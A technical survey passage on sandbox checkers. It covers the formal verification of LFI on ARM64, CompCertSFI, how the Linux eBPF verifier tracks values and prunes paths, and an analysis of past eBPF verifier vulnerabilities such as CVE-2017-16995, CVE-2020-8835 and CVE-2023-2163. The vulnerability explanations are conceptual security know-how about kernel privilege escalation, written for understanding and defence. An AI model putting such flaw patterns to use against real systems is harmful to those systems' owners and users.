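ARM64 is much easier to check than x86, because every instruction is four bytes long and starts at a multiple of four. LFI therefore needs no bundles on ARM64. It gives each program 4 GiB of memory and reserves two registers. Register x21 holds the sandbox's starting address, which is a multiple of 4 GiB, so its lower 32 bits are zero. Register x18 holds the address the program is about to use.

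With some exceptions, mainly for the stack, the checker enforces three rules:

- No instruction may change x21.
- Only one form of ADD may change x18. It adds the lower 32 bits of some register to x21.
- Every read or write must take its address from x18.

Suppose a program wants to load a value from the address in x5. Sotoudeh and Yedidia show how the compiler rewrites the load:

```
before    ldur x2, [x5]

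after     add  x18, x21, w5, uxtw
          ldur x2, [x18]
```

Here w5 means the lower 32 bits of x5, and uxtw tells the processor to treat the upper 32 bits as zero. If the sandbox starts at 0x700000000 (28 GiB) and x5 holds a stray pointer, the addition works out as follows:

```
x5     0x000055809ABCDEF0
w5             0x9ABCDEF0
x21    0x0000000700000000
x18    0x000000079ABCDEF0
```

The load reads from inside the sandbox. An address already in the sandbox would have stayed unchanged, as with the 1993 masks.

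Hostile code gains nothing by jumping past the ADD, because x18, like the dedicated registers of Wahbe and colleagues, still holds an address from an earlier guard. Their guard took two instructions, so their checker had to make sure that the program always completed both. The ARM64 guard is a single instruction, so x18 is never half-guarded.

### Verifying one instruction at a time

As a result, the LFI checker can be little more than a list of allowed instructions. It accepts a program if all its instructions are on the list, regardless of their order. Sotoudeh and Yedidia call such a checker stateless because whether it accepts one instruction never depends on another.

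To verify a stateless checker, they needed an invariant, a condition that is true when the program starts and stays true after every instruction. Theirs has four parts:

- x21 holds the start of the sandbox.
- x18 and the stack pointer are inside the sandbox or within 128 MiB of it.
- The next instruction is inside the sandbox.
- x30, which holds return addresses, points into the sandbox or to one of three entry points in the runtime.

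They then had to show that if the invariant is true before any allowed instruction runs, the instruction cannot successfully access memory outside the sandbox, and afterward either the program has stopped or the invariant is still true. If this holds for each instruction separately, it holds for every program made of them. For example, copying x0 into x18 would fail the test, because x0 could contain a host address. The guard passes because its result is in the sandbox whatever the other register contains.

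The 128 MiB margin exists because some ARM instructions read from the stack and then move the stack pointer. If the pointer is at the very start of the sandbox, one such instruction can leave it eight bytes outside. The runtime keeps the 4 GiB on either side unmapped, so the next access through the pointer stops the program. A long series of these instructions cannot creep towards the host's memory, because the second one already fails. (Sotoudeh and Yedidia verified a second mode too, which packs sandboxes more tightly.)

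An ARM64 instruction has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possible instructions. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the checker on all of them. For each instruction the checker accepted, their software used an existing formal specification of ARM64 to work out its effects, with symbols in place of actual register values. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looked for a starting state in which the invariant was true but the instruction broke a rule.

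A write can cover both unmapped memory and host memory, and they did not know whether every ARM chip would detect the fault before changing the host's bytes. They therefore required each instruction to be safe even if the processor detected faults only after the instruction had taken effect.

The invariant, about 20 lines long, was the only LFI-specific part written by hand. Verifying each mode took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine. This exposed mistakes and omissions in LFI's written specification, including its account of runtime calls, but no errors in the checker.

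Earlier versions of the checker were unsound. Sotoudeh and Yedidia report that they had allowed some instructions without realising that these could change registers in unexpected ways. Native Client's developers had made the same kind of mistake with the BSF instruction. Going through every instruction is a good remedy because nobody has to guess which ones might cause problems.

This method also avoids RockSalt's problem with hand-translated C. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the real checker on every instruction it could receive, so a mistake in its decoder would have shown up as an accepted unsafe instruction. We must still trust the ARM specification, the solver, the software that connects them, and the simple loop that applies the checker to a whole program.

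### What the LFI proof leaves out

Sotoudeh and Yedidia assumed that the runtime was correct, so their proof holds only if the runtime leaves the right memory unmapped. The proof does not cover flaws in how the runtime handles requests.

The tools could not process atomic instructions, which let threads update shared memory without interfering with one another. Sotoudeh and Yedidia commented out the parts of the ARM specification that caused the problem, saying they weren't concerned with races between threads. The proof therefore covers a simplified version of these instructions. This gap is smaller than it would have been for Native Client. LFI's guards work on registers, which other threads cannot change, so a race over ordinary data shouldn't undo a guard.

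The proof does not cover the x86-64 version of LFI either. That version has to treat certain instruction sequences as single units, as Native Client did with masked jumps, and there are too many possible sequences to check one by one. Sotoudeh and Yedidia suggest checking families of instructions together by representing some of their bits as symbols.

### LFI after the proof

LFI has since changed, and LLVM's documentation describes a version that uses x27 and x28 in place of x21 and x18. The renaming is trivial, but two other changes affect what the proof would have to show.

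LFI used to store the addresses of the runtime's entry points on the first page of the sandbox. Yedidia, Garfinkel and colleagues explain in *[RFC] Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)* that this was undesirable because masking sends null pointers to that page. LFI now stores the addresses just before the sandbox, so a program has to read a few bytes outside its 4 GiB to call the runtime. The verified property, that no read outside the 4 GiB ever succeeds, would need an exception for these reads.

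The other change lets a program load any value into x30, the register that holds return addresses, as long as a guard follows before the next jump. Until the guard runs, x30 can point anywhere, which breaks the 2025 invariant. A checker that looks at each instruction alone could not safely allow both this load and an ordinary return. The delay lets the processor verify a cryptographic signature on the return address before the guard destroys the signature.

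The 2025 proof therefore does not apply to this version. Sotoudeh and Yedidia's method could probably handle the new location of the entry points with a small change to the invariant and another 20-hour run, but the new treatment of x30 would take more work. For x86-64, according to LLVM's documentation, the rewriting of jumps and memory accesses is not yet implemented.

*Kage* (Yedidia, 2026) describes a prototype that uses LFI to confine Linux kernel modules, which normally run with full access to the kernel. So far it can confine simple modules that only compute, and the aim is to confine real device drivers. Kage checks the types of values that pass between a module and the kernel, and gives the module opaque handles in place of kernel pointers. A proof about the LFI checker would not cover the code that does this, yet a driver that can misuse its calls to the kernel may be able to do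 harm without escaping its sandbox.

### Sandboxing through a verified compiler

Another approach is to verify the compiler instead of using a checker. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of programs. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) describes CompCertSFI, an extension of CompCert with a formal proof that the programs it compiles obey a sandboxing policy.

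CompCertSFI adds guards early, while the program is still in a simple language similar to C. Later compiler stages can then optimise the guards along with the rest of the program. A conventional SFI checker would reject much of the optimised code, because it looks for guards in a fixed form.

CompCert preserves meaning only for programs whose behaviour is defined, and C leaves a lot undefined. If a program reads past the end of an array, CompCert may translate it into anything, including code that leaves the sandbox. The usual guard, masking the bits of a pointer, doesn't solve this because C doesn't define the result.

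CompCertSFI therefore represents every pointer as an integer. Only just before the program uses the pointer does it mask the integer and add the result to the sandbox's address. It also gives operations such as division by zero an arbitrary but definite result. These changes give every program defined behaviour, so CompCert's proof extends the guarantee to the assembly code.

This approach suits a host that compiles the source code itself, as an aircraft manufacturer could when combining software from several suppliers. It doesn't suit a browser that downloads finished machine code, because the browser cannot tell which compiler produced it. The host must also trust the tools that turn CompCert's assembly code into a running program, whereas a machine-code checker inspects their output.

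### Designing for proof

LFI was easy to verify largely because Sotoudeh and Yedidia changed its rules. The original design sometimes let a program change the stack pointer without a guard if it used the pointer soon afterwards, because a bad value would then cause a fault. The checker therefore had to look ahead in the program. Sotoudeh and Yedidia removed this optimisation, found that it made little difference to speed, and could then verify each instruction separately. The LLVM documentation lists the same optimisation as possible future work, so LLVM's developers may eventually have to choose between a little speed and a much simpler proof.

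Morrisett and colleagues kept Native Client's rules but replaced its checker. They write that they "couldn't stomach the idea" of verifying a hand-written x86 decoder, so they generated one from patterns.

Software that wasn't designed to be verified usually takes far more work to verify. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching. The only changes to the kernel were bug fixes and a few minor edits. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly required about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 240 lines of proof per line of code. AI agents did the verification in 102 days, including the time spent building the framework.

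These figures aren't directly comparable, because the xv6 theorem covers an entire kernel and the programs running on it, while Sotoudeh and Yedidia verified a single property and could use an existing specification of ARM64. But the xv6 result weakens one argument for simple designs, that long proofs take too much human labour. Rocq checks the proof however long it is, so nobody has to read all 1.6 million lines.

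People still have to read the theorem and the machine model, because a proof assistant cannot check whether either describes what they need. A simple design makes both easier to read, which will matter even if proofs become easy to produce. For example, anyone who wants to know what Sotoudeh and Yedidia verified about LFI can start with an invariant of about 20 lines.

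## How does the Linux eBPF verifier decide that a program is safe?

eBPF lets people add small programs to a running Linux kernel without changing the kernel's source code or restarting the machine. A program attaches to a hook, which is a point in the kernel such as the arrival of a network packet or the start of a system call, and the kernel runs it whenever that event occurs. People use eBPF to filter and redirect traffic, measure performance and watch for attacks.

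eBPF is named after the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which Steven McCanne and Van Jacobson designed in the early 1990s. A tool that displays network traffic usually needs only a few of the packets passing through a machine, and copying every packet out of the kernel wastes time. With BPF, the tool could give the kernel a short filter that selected which packets to copy. Filters could only jump forwards, so they always finished. An interpreter in the kernel checked each read against the packet's length as the filter ran.

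The extended version, eBPF, joined the kernel in 2014 and can do much more. Dejaeghere and colleagues describe a machine with ten general registers, a 512-byte stack and a read-only register that points to the stack. Programs keep larger amounts of data in maps, tables that they can share with other programs. They can also call selected kernel functions, known as helper functions. As eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains, the kernel translates eBPF programs into machine code and runs them in kernel mode, so an unsafe program could corrupt memory, leak secrets or hang the machine.

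The eBPF verifier tries to prove before a program runs that every memory access is safe, whereas software fault isolation relies on guards. This suits the kernel because the data a program may use (packets, map entries, parts of kernel structures) is scattered through memory, not held in one region to which a mask could confine accesses.

### Three stages of checking

Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Research Update*, divide the verifier's work into three stages. The verifier first scans the instructions in order for operations that eBPF forbids. It then examines every possible jump and rejects programs that jump outside their own code or contain unreachable instructions. Native Client's validator did little more than these first two stages.

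The last stage, which Wang and Zhang call full-path analysis, follows the program's possible paths and records what each register and stack slot could contain. They counted 20 security properties that this stage enforces for programs from ordinary users. These properties keep a program within the memory it may use and stop it from leaking kernel information, hanging the kernel or overflowing its stack.

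### A packet read, one instruction at a time

The instructions below open a test program in a kernel patch by the eBPF maintainer Daniel Borkmann. They read the first byte of a packet after checking that the packet has one. The right-hand column gives the verifier's record in words:

```
0  r2 = *(u32 *)(r1 + 0)   r2: packet pointer, offset 0, 0 bytes readable
1  r3 = *(u32 *)(r1 + 4)   r3: end of packet
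2  r1 = r2                 r1: packet pointer, offset 0, 0 bytes readable
3  r1 += 1                 r1: packet pointer, offset 1, 0 bytes readable
4  if r1 > r3 goto 13      if it continues to 5: 1 byte readable
5  r1 = *(u8 *)(r2 + 0)    r1: number from 0 to 255
```

At the start, r1 points to the context, a structure that describes the event. The verifier has a description of this structure, so it can tell that instruction 0 loads the packet's starting address and instruction 1 loads its end address. The packet might be empty, so the verifier doesn't allow the program to read from it yet.

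Instruction 3 makes r1 point just past the first byte, and instruction 4 compares that address with the end of the packet. If r1 is beyond the end, the first byte doesn't exist and the program jumps away. If the program continues to instruction 5, the packet has at least one byte. The verifier therefore marks one byte as readable for every pointer derived from the same start, including r2, and allows the read. A byte holds a number from 0 to 255, so the verifier replaces its record for r1 with that range.

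Without instruction 4, the verifier would have rejected instruction 5. It would also reject a read of the packet at instruction 13, because the packet may be empty on that path. The comparison serves as a guard, but it is ordinary program code that a careful programmer would have included anyway.

The verifier's rules for these comparisons have to match the arithmetic exactly. Patch notes for the Linux kernel's *bpf* code describe two equivalent ways for a program to check for eight bytes, which are to exit early if `data + 8 > data_end` or if `data + 7 >= data_end`. The verifier once accepted the first version but rejected the second, because it marked one byte too few as readable.

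Each kind of pointer has its own rules. A program can't use a plain number as an address, so it can't make up a pointer to the host's memory. A map lookup returns either a pointer to an entry or zero, and the program must rule out zero before it reads the entry. The verifier has a list of the fields in kernel structures that a program may read or write. A program can save a pointer on its stack, where the verifier tracks each slot, but an ordinary user's program can't store one in a map, because another program could then read a kernel address from the map.

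### Recording what a number could be

Suppose the program now uses the byte in r1 as an index into a 256-byte array. Every value a byte can hold, from 0 to 255, is a valid index, so the verifier accepts the read without a bounds check. If the array had only 200 bytes, the program would first have to check that r1 was below 200.

The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which means it runs through the program with sets of possible values in place of actual ones. According to *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026), the verifier at first tracked only whether a number was constant or unknown. Programs could not yet read an array at an index they had computed.

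The verifier's records are now much more detailed. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes five records for each register in an early test version of Linux 7.1. Four are intervals, each with a lowest and a highest value. If r1 is between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10 to it, the new interval is 12 to 16.

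The verifier keeps four intervals for each register, a signed and an unsigned one for the whole register and another two for its lower 32 bits. The same bits can represent different numbers, and eBPF has both signed and unsigned comparisons, so both kinds of interval are necessary. For example, a register of 64 ones is −1 as a signed number and 2^64 − 1 as an unsigned one. The intervals for the lower 32 bits are there because some instructions use only those bits.

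A set of values can have a narrow unsigned interval but a useless signed one. The program in Borkmann's patch then adds 0x7fffffffffffff10 to its byte. As an unsigned number, the result lies between 0x7fffffffffffff10 and 0x800000000000000f, a range of only 256 values. Those values include both the largest and the most negative signed numbers, so a signed interval that holds them all must cover every 64-bit number.

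The fifth record is a tristate number, or tnum, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. For example, the tnum 01x0, where x is unknown, means the number is either 0100 (4) or 0110 (6). Tnums can express facts that intervals cannot, such as that a number is even. The kernel stores a tnum as two integers, a value and a mask. The value holds the known bits, with zeros in the unknown places, and the mask has a 1 wherever a bit is unknown. For 01x0, the value is 0100 and the mask is 0010.

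Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath (2026), in *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq*, reproduce the kernel's code for adding two tnums. It amounts to this:

```
lowest  = a.value + b.value
highest = lowest + a.mask + b.mask
unknown = (lowest XOR highest) OR a.mask OR b.mask
result  = value: lowest AND NOT unknown
          mask:  unknown
```

The XOR marks the bits where the lowest and highest possible sums differ, because a carry might change them. Adding 2 to 01x0 gives a lowest sum of 0110 (6) and a highest of 1000 (8). These differ in their first three bits, so the result is xxx0, which allows every even number from 0 to 14. The interval for the same sum is 6 to 8. Neither record is exact, but only 6 and 8, the correct answers, satisfy both.

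An abstract operation is sound if its result includes everything the real operation could produce. An operation that always returned "all bits unknown" would be sound but useless, so developers also want precision. For example, multiplying 3 by x1, which means 1 or 3, can produce only 3 or 9. The kernel's old method gave xxx1, which allows eight numbers, because it treated two copies of the same unknown bit as independent. The method by Edamana and colleagues, which Linux adopted in version 6.18, works out the result for each value of the bit and combines the two. It gives x0x1, which allows four numbers. For 8-bit numbers, it finds the best possible tnum in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for the old method.

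Edamana and colleagues also proved the method sound in Rocq for numbers of any width. Earlier researchers had used an automatic solver, which could not handle multiplication beyond 8 bits. As with RockSalt, the proof does not cover the C code that people actually run. Edamana and colleagues verified a slightly different version, because their tools did not support the way the kernel passes tnums between functions.

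### Combining intervals and bit patterns

The verifier passes information between its records to make each of them tighter. Vishwanathan and colleagues give an example where this falls short. Suppose a register has the interval 10 to 14 and the tnum 1x0x:

```
interval 10 to 14    10, 11, 12, 13, 14
tnum 1x0x            8, 9, 12, 13
in both              12, 13
```

The best possible result is the interval 12 to 13 with the tnum 110x, but the verifier they studied passed only summaries between the interval and the tnum. The tnum's lowest and highest members are 8 and 13, so the verifier shrank the interval to 10 to 13. To refine the tnum, it looked for leading bits shared by the ends of the interval. In binary, 10 is 1010 and 13 is 1101, which share only the first 1, and the tnum already had that bit. The interval stayed at 10 to 13, even though the tnum has no members between 9 and 12, which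 rules out 10 and 11.

The result is sound because it includes 12 and 13, the values the register can hold, but imprecise because it also includes 10 and 11. If the program subtracts 12 and uses the result as an array index, the real index is 0 or 1. The verifier computes an interval of −2 to 1, so it rejects the safe program because the index might be negative. If the exchange had instead produced an interval containing only 12, the verifier could have accepted a program that was unsafe when the register held 13.

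Linux developers have since adopted an operation by Vishwanathan and colleagues that finds the next number that fits a tnum. Starting from 10, it finds 12. The interval becomes 12 to 13, and both numbers start with the bits 110, so the tnum becomes 110x.

In April 2026, Eduard Zingerman replaced the four intervals with two circular numbers, one for 64 bits and one for 32. A comment in the Linux kernel (2026) source compares the 32-bit numbers to a clock face with 0 at 12 o'clock. A circular number is an arc drawn clockwise on this face, and it may pass 12. The range from −1 to 1 is a short arc across the top, whether the program treats the numbers as signed or unsigned. An ordinary unsigned interval containing the same values would have to run from 0 to the largest number.

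### Following every path

At a conditional jump, the verifier first tries to work out which way the program will go. If r1 is between 5 and 15, a jump that depends on r1 > 10 could go either way. The verifier then explores both paths, with 11 to 15 as the interval on one and 5 to 10 on the other. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

```
pending = [(first instruction, starting state)]

while pending is not empty:
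    take one (ip, state) from pending
    repeat until this path stops:
        if a saved state at ip covers this one: stop this path
        if the instruction at ip is unsafe in this state: reject
        if it ends the program: stop this path
        update the state
        if it is a conditional jump that could go either way:
            add the jump's destination and its state to pending
        move ip to the next instruction on this path

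accept
```

Keeping the paths separate makes the analysis more precise. Suppose a program sets r6 to 0 on one path and to 100 on another. A checker that merged these values into the interval 0 to 100 would have to allow for 50, which never occurs. But the number of paths can double at every branch, so 20 branches in a row can produce about a million paths. The verifier also goes through loops one iteration at a time (Zingerman 2026, *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*). It rejects a program if it has to examine more than a million instructions in total.

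The verifier explores some paths that can never happen. Suppose the interval for r1 is 0 to 15 but its tnum is binary 1111, so r1 must be 15. At a jump that depended on r1 ≤ 10, an older version of the verifier considered only the interval and so explored both sides. On one side, the interval became 0 to 10, which contradicted the tnum of 1111. Exploring an impossible path cannot make an unsafe program pass, but it wastes time, and the verifier may reject the program for an error in code that will never run.

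### Skipping paths that look the same

State pruning keeps the number of paths manageable. The verifier saves its records at certain points in the program. If another path reaches the same point, and every state possible on the new path was already possible on the old one, the verifier skips the rest of the new path. For example, if it has checked the remaining instructions with r1 between 0 and 7, it doesn't need to check them again with r1 between 2 and 5.

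Requiring this of every register would prevent most skipping, so the verifier leaves some out of the comparison. It ignores registers that the remaining code never reads. It can also ignore differences between numbers if their exact values did not affect any safety decision. It finds the numbers that did affect one by tracing backwards from each decision through the instructions that led to it.

Wrongly skipping a path is dangerous because the verifier never checks the code that follows with that path's values. Suppose r6 is 0 on one path and can be as large as a million on another, and the remaining code uses r6 as an index into a small array. If the verifier wrongly leaves r6 out when it compares the two paths, it accepts the program after checking only the path where r6 is 0. Sisto (2025), in *On the security of eBPF Linux kernel extensions*, describes a flaw of this kind, CVE-2023-2163.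 A wrong interval may do no harm if the program never uses that number in an address, but a wrongly skipped path leaves all the later code unchecked for the new values.

The change to circular numbers introduced another such mistake, which Zingerman fixed the next day, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/cnum_defs.h* (2026). The pruning code still compared the lowest and highest values of each range. His example is a 32-bit arc that starts at 2,147,483,632, continues to the largest number, 4,294,967,295, and wraps around to 16. Because this arc includes both 0 and the largest number, the comparison treated it as covering every 32-bit number. A new path with a value between 256 and 512 would have passed, although the arc excludes those numbers. Zingerman replaced the comparison with a test of whether one arc lies inside another, and checked it with a model checker,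 a tool that searches for inputs that break a stated property.

### From accepted program to machine code

The kernel edits a program after accepting it. The program is written for a simplified version of the context, so the kernel replaces loads from that version with loads from its real data structures. This is why instructions 0 and 1 in the packet example appear to load 32-bit numbers, although they load addresses, which have 64 bits on most machines. The kernel also adds some run-time protections, for example against division by zero and, in programs loaded by ordinary users, against speculative execution attacks.

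The just-in-time (JIT) compiler then translates the edited bytecode. The editing and the translation both come after the main analysis, so the host has to trust them. Dejaeghere and colleagues mention work by Nelson and others that applied formal methods to the kernel's JIT compilers.

The host must also trust the helper functions. When a program calls one, the verifier checks that each argument has the right type and range. For instance, if a helper fills a buffer, the verifier checks that the buffer is large enough. The verifier does not analyse the helper's code, which is part of the kernel. Sisto counts more than 200 helpers, while Native Client's runtime offered fewer than 40 calls.

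### How large the verifier has become

The verifier had roughly 2,000 lines when it joined the kernel in 2014. By March 2026, its main file, verifier.c, had 26,200 lines, of which 18,722 were code. That is about 60 times the size of the core of the LFI checker. Another file of 9,745 lines handles the type information that the verifier uses.

In April 2026, Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains eBPF, moved parts of the verifier's main file, verifier.c, into new files without changing what the code does. The new files include 1,552 lines for comparing states, 934 for tracing backwards and 2,457 for editing accepted programs. In *Merge branch 'bpf-split-verifier-c'*, Starovoitov (2026) noted that verifier.c still had about 20,000 lines and that splitting it further would be harder.

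Much of the growth came from efforts to accept more programs. Wang and Zhang list support for function calls in 2017, loops with a fixed limit in 2019, and a helper that runs loops in 2021. Some of the new code doesn't make safety decisions, such as the system added in Linux 7.3 to explain to programmers why the verifier rejected their code.

Researchers have proved parts of the verifier correct. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that a tool called Agni has proved the verifier's arithmetic and jump operations sound in versions up to the first test release of Linux 7.1. Wang and Zhang wrote in 2025 that they knew of no proof for the full-path analysis as a whole, which must also handle pointer types, pruning and the rules for helpers correctly.

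## What flaws were found in the eBPF verifier, and how did Linux respond?

In *Analysis of the eBPF Vulnerabilities in the Linux Kernel*, Rizza, Sisto and Valenza (2026) of the Politecnico di Torino studied 249 eBPF-related records published between 2014 and April 2025 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known security flaws. In a talk that drew on the study, Sisto put the flaws' average severity at 6.3 out of 10. The flaws remained unpatched for a median of 737 days and an average of 1,038, and severe flaws were not fixed any faster.

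Researchers disagree about how many of eBPF's flaws to blame on the verifier. *SoK* (Huang, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier has more CVE records than any other part of eBPF. The paper also counts 325 memory errors that syzbot, Google's automatic kernel-testing service, had reported in eBPF since January 2016, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Huang and colleagues blame the verifier for all 325, because programs it had accepted triggered them. However, *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) combined kernel fixes, syzbot reports and CVE records, and found that most failures occurred in the runtime, which includes maps and helper functions.

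Chen and colleagues' way of sorting the flaws is more informative about the verifier, because a bug in a helper function can corrupt memory even when the verifier has checked the program correctly, much as Native Client's browser interfaces could fail after a correct validation. Some eBPF flaws don't involve a program. For example, CVE-2024-56614 was in a system call that deletes an entry from one type of map. The code checked the entry's index as an unsigned number but used it as a signed one, so it could write outside the map. Sisto traces this flaw to Linux 4.18, released in 2018.

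CVE counts from 2024 onwards also need care, because the kernel project began issuing its own CVE numbers that February and assigns one to almost any fix that might affect security.

### Wrong records of numbers

The verifier's own flaws are easiest to understand by comparing its record of a value with the value itself. In CVE-2017-16995, a program loaded a 32-bit constant made up entirely of ones. The processor filled the upper half of the register with zeros, but the verifier recorded it as filled with ones:

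```
verifier's record    0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF    (−1)
actual value         0x00000000FFFFFFFF    (4,294,967,295)
```

If the program then compared the register with −1, the verifier treated the two as equal and checked only the path for that case. When the program ran, it took the other, unchecked path.

CVE-2020-8835, which Manfred Paul reported, came from working out the lower 32 bits of a register from the ends of its 64-bit interval. Suppose the interval runs from 1 to 4,294,967,297:

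```
lowest     0x00000000 00000001
highest    0x00000001 00000001
```

Both ends of the interval have a lower half of 1, so the verifier recorded the lower half as exactly 1. But the interval also contains every number in between, so the lower half could be any value.

CVE-2021-3490 was a flaw in how the verifier tracked the results of bitwise operations such as AND. If the lower 32 bits of both inputs were known, the verifier's 32-bit code skipped its update and left the 64-bit code to record the result. But the 64-bit code did so only if all 64 bits of both inputs were known. For example, if a register's lower half was 1 and its upper half was unknown, a bitwise AND with 2 set the lower half to 0, but the verifier's 32-bit minimum stayed at 1.

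The verifier still has bugs that mix up 32-bit and 64-bit values. vuln.today's *Ebpf*, a list of recent flaws, describes CVE-2026-98041, which became public in September 2026. For one conditional jump, which tests whether the lower 32 bits of a register are non-zero, the verifier applied its rule for all 64 bits and concluded that the jump would always happen. But the lower 32 bits can be zero when the full value is not, so the program could continue along a path that the verifier had ruled out.

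Even a small error in the verifier's records is dangerous, because eBPF has no address mask as a second safeguard. In an SFI system, a wrong number usually sends a write to the wrong place inside the sandbox, but in eBPF it can send the write into the kernel's own data.

### Wrong assumptions about pointers

A map lookup or memory request may return null (zero), so the verifier normally forbids arithmetic on the result until the program has tested for null. *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) attributes CVE-2022-23222 to the verifier's failure to apply this ban to certain types of pointer. If the program added 8 to a null result and then tested for null, the verifier recorded the sum as 0 when it was really 8.

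In CVE-2021-4204, the verifier failed to check an argument to a helper function. A program can reserve a block of memory in a buffer and later pass the block to a helper that submits it. The helper requires a pointer to the start of the block, but the verifier did not enforce this and the helper did no check of its own, so a pointer to somewhere beyond the block could corrupt memory.

### Paths that the verifier skipped

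CVE-2023-2163 is the pruning flaw in which the verifier checked a path where r6 was 0 and skipped one where r6 could be very large. According to Google's *Lessons from the buzz*, the verifier had failed to mark some registers as ones whose exact values mattered, so it left them out when it compared the two paths. Sisto's version numbers show that the flaw was in the kernel from Linux 5.3, in 2019, until 2023.

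OSV's *CVE-2026-43009* describes a similar mistake. Some atomic instructions write a register's value to memory and load the memory's old value into the same register. When the verifier traced backwards to find which values mattered, it treated the register only as an input. It therefore lost track of the value loaded from memory and could again skip a path it needed to check.

CVE-2026-90217, from September 2026, concerned the type of a value. A program can step through the kernel's list of running tasks with an iterator, which keeps its place in the list. Meanwhile, the program must hold a lock that stops the kernel from freeing the tasks. If the program releases the lock, the verifier marks the iterator as untrusted, even if the program takes the lock again. The pruning code compared several properties of iterators but not this mark, so it could skip a path with an untrusted iterator because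 it had already checked one where the program held the lock throughout. The verifier then treated the iterator as protected, although the task it referred to might no longer exist.

The mistake affected kernels from Linux 6.7 onwards. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026) records a patch from August that adds the missing comparison in one line. Pruning is hard to get right because its rules must cover everything the verifier tracks. Each time developers add a property, they must also decide whether two paths that differ in it can be treated as the same.

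### Errors after a correct check

CVE-2021-29154 was a flaw in the kernel's JIT compilers, which miscalculated the distance of some jumps. Invicti's *eBPF vulnerabilities ecosystem and security model* explains that optimising code during generation can cause such errors. The machine code then jumped somewhere other than the instruction the verifier had checked. On x86, it could land in the middle of an instruction, a kind of jump that Native Client's bundles were designed to prevent.

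The verifier and compiler can also fail together. In July 2026, Min-gyu Kim reported such a case in *bpf, s390* on s390x, the architecture of IBM mainframes. In eBPF, a 32-bit addition clears the upper half of the register, but the corresponding s390x instruction leaves it unchanged. The verifier therefore marks the additions that need an extra instruction to clear it. The verifier could fail to mark an addition on a path it had pruned. It then recorded the upper half as zero, while the real register still held its old contents there.

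Kim used AI to help find and analyse the flaw, and gained root (full administrator) access from an ordinary account on a test machine that let such accounts load eBPF programs. Kim blamed a change in Linux 6.18, but Zingerman replied that the cause was probably an older omission in how the verifier compares states.

### What audits and fuzzing found

NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the verifier's code for the eBPF Foundation in 2024. One flaw it reported was in how the verifier handled registers that differ by a fixed amount. If the verifier has determined that r2 is always r1 plus 4, it can use a test of r1 to limit the possible values of r2. The verifier applied the difference incorrectly, so it could accept a program that accessed memory out of bounds.

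Fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of generated inputs, takes less effort than an audit but tends to find shallower errors. Most random eBPF programs are invalid, so the verifier rejects them before it does any difficult reasoning. *BeePL* (2025) notes that fuzzers therefore find mainly simple memory errors. When Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller, the fuzzer behind syzbot, on Linux 5.10, it reached much of the eBPF code but explored only a narrow range of behaviour. Some researchers have therefore built fuzzers that generate valid programs, as *Understanding the Security of Linux eBPF Subsystem* (2023) did. Google's Buzzer, which targets the verifier, found CVE-2023-2163.

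A false acceptance is also hard to notice, because an unsafe program doesn't necessarily crash. In 2024, Hao Sun and Zhendong Su addressed this with a method called state embedding. They ran a program that the verifier had accepted, noted the actual values in its registers, added checks for those values, and gave the new program to the verifier. If the verifier's records of possible values excluded one that had occurred, the records were wrong. Within a month, Sun and Su had found 15 previously unknown logic errors, two of which could give an ordinary user administrator rights.

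Much smaller checkers can have bugs too. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for proofs that accompany eBPF programs, an approach that goes back to Necula and Lee. Keel's developers proved it sound, then tested it and BCF's earlier eBPF proof checker on about 64 million altered proofs. Keel never crashed or hung. The tests exposed several bugs in BCF's checker, including some that made it dereference a null pointer. A 180-byte proof could trigger one of these.

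### What Agni's proofs cover

Agni can show that part of the verifier never produces wrong records, whereas testing can only find examples of them. It translates the kernel's C code for arithmetic and jumps into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether any input could produce a wrong record.

Agni proves each arithmetic operation sound for the intervals as well as the tnums. For a jump on a condition *C*, the statement for a single register is:

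*x* ∈ *R* and *C*(*x*) imply *x* ∈ *R′*

Here *R* is the set of values the verifier records before the jump, and *R′* is the set it records on the path where *C* is true. *R′* must include every value possible on that path. The corresponding rule applies to the path where *C* is false. The bugs behind CVE-2020-8835 and CVE-2021-3490 both violated rules of this kind, so such proofs should rule out similar bugs in the code they cover.

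The proofs assume that at least one real value fits the records, which may not be true on a path that can never run. They also do not cover pointer types, pruning, helper functions or JIT compilers, where most of the flaws described above occurred.

Some range errors also fall outside the proofs. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) describes one that arose when a program loaded a return value from the kernel. The verifier combined the range of valid return values with bounds from the register's previous contents. It could then treat the register as holding one exact value when it actually held another. The error was in the verifier's code for handling memory loads, so a proof about arithmetic and jumps would not have caught it.

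The proofs also go out of date. The ones Vishwanathan and colleagues report cover the verifier's four intervals, not the circular numbers that have since replaced them. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) points out that frequent changes to the verifier make it harder to prove all of it sound.

JIT compilers have had separate proofs. In 2020, Luke Nelson and colleagues wrote a formal specification of a correct eBPF compiler and used it to verify a new compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors. They also found and fixed 16 bugs in five existing compilers. The miscalculated jumps of CVE-2021-29154 became public in 2021. Similar errors still occur on less common processors. In September 2026, vuln.today listed a wrong jump calculation in the LoongArch compiler and another on RISC-V that skipped four bytes too many.

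### The dispute over ordinary users

In October 2015, Alexei Starovoitov wrote a patch that let users without administrator rights load certain eBPF programs, mainly filters for their own network connections. This feature, known as unprivileged eBPF, arrived in Linux 4.4 in January 2016, along with a setting that let administrators turn it off.

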